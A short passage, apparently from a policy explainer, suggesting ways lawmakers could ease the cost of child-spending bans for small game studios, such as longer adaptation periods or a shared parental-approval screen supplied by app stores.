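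Lawmakers could reduce these costs while still applying the bans to small studios, whose games can cost a child just as much money. They could give small companies more than 12 months to adapt, or have app stores supply every developer with the same parental approval screen and age information in a standard format. A shared tool would save the small studio much of its €100,000, an amount that matters little to the large publisher.
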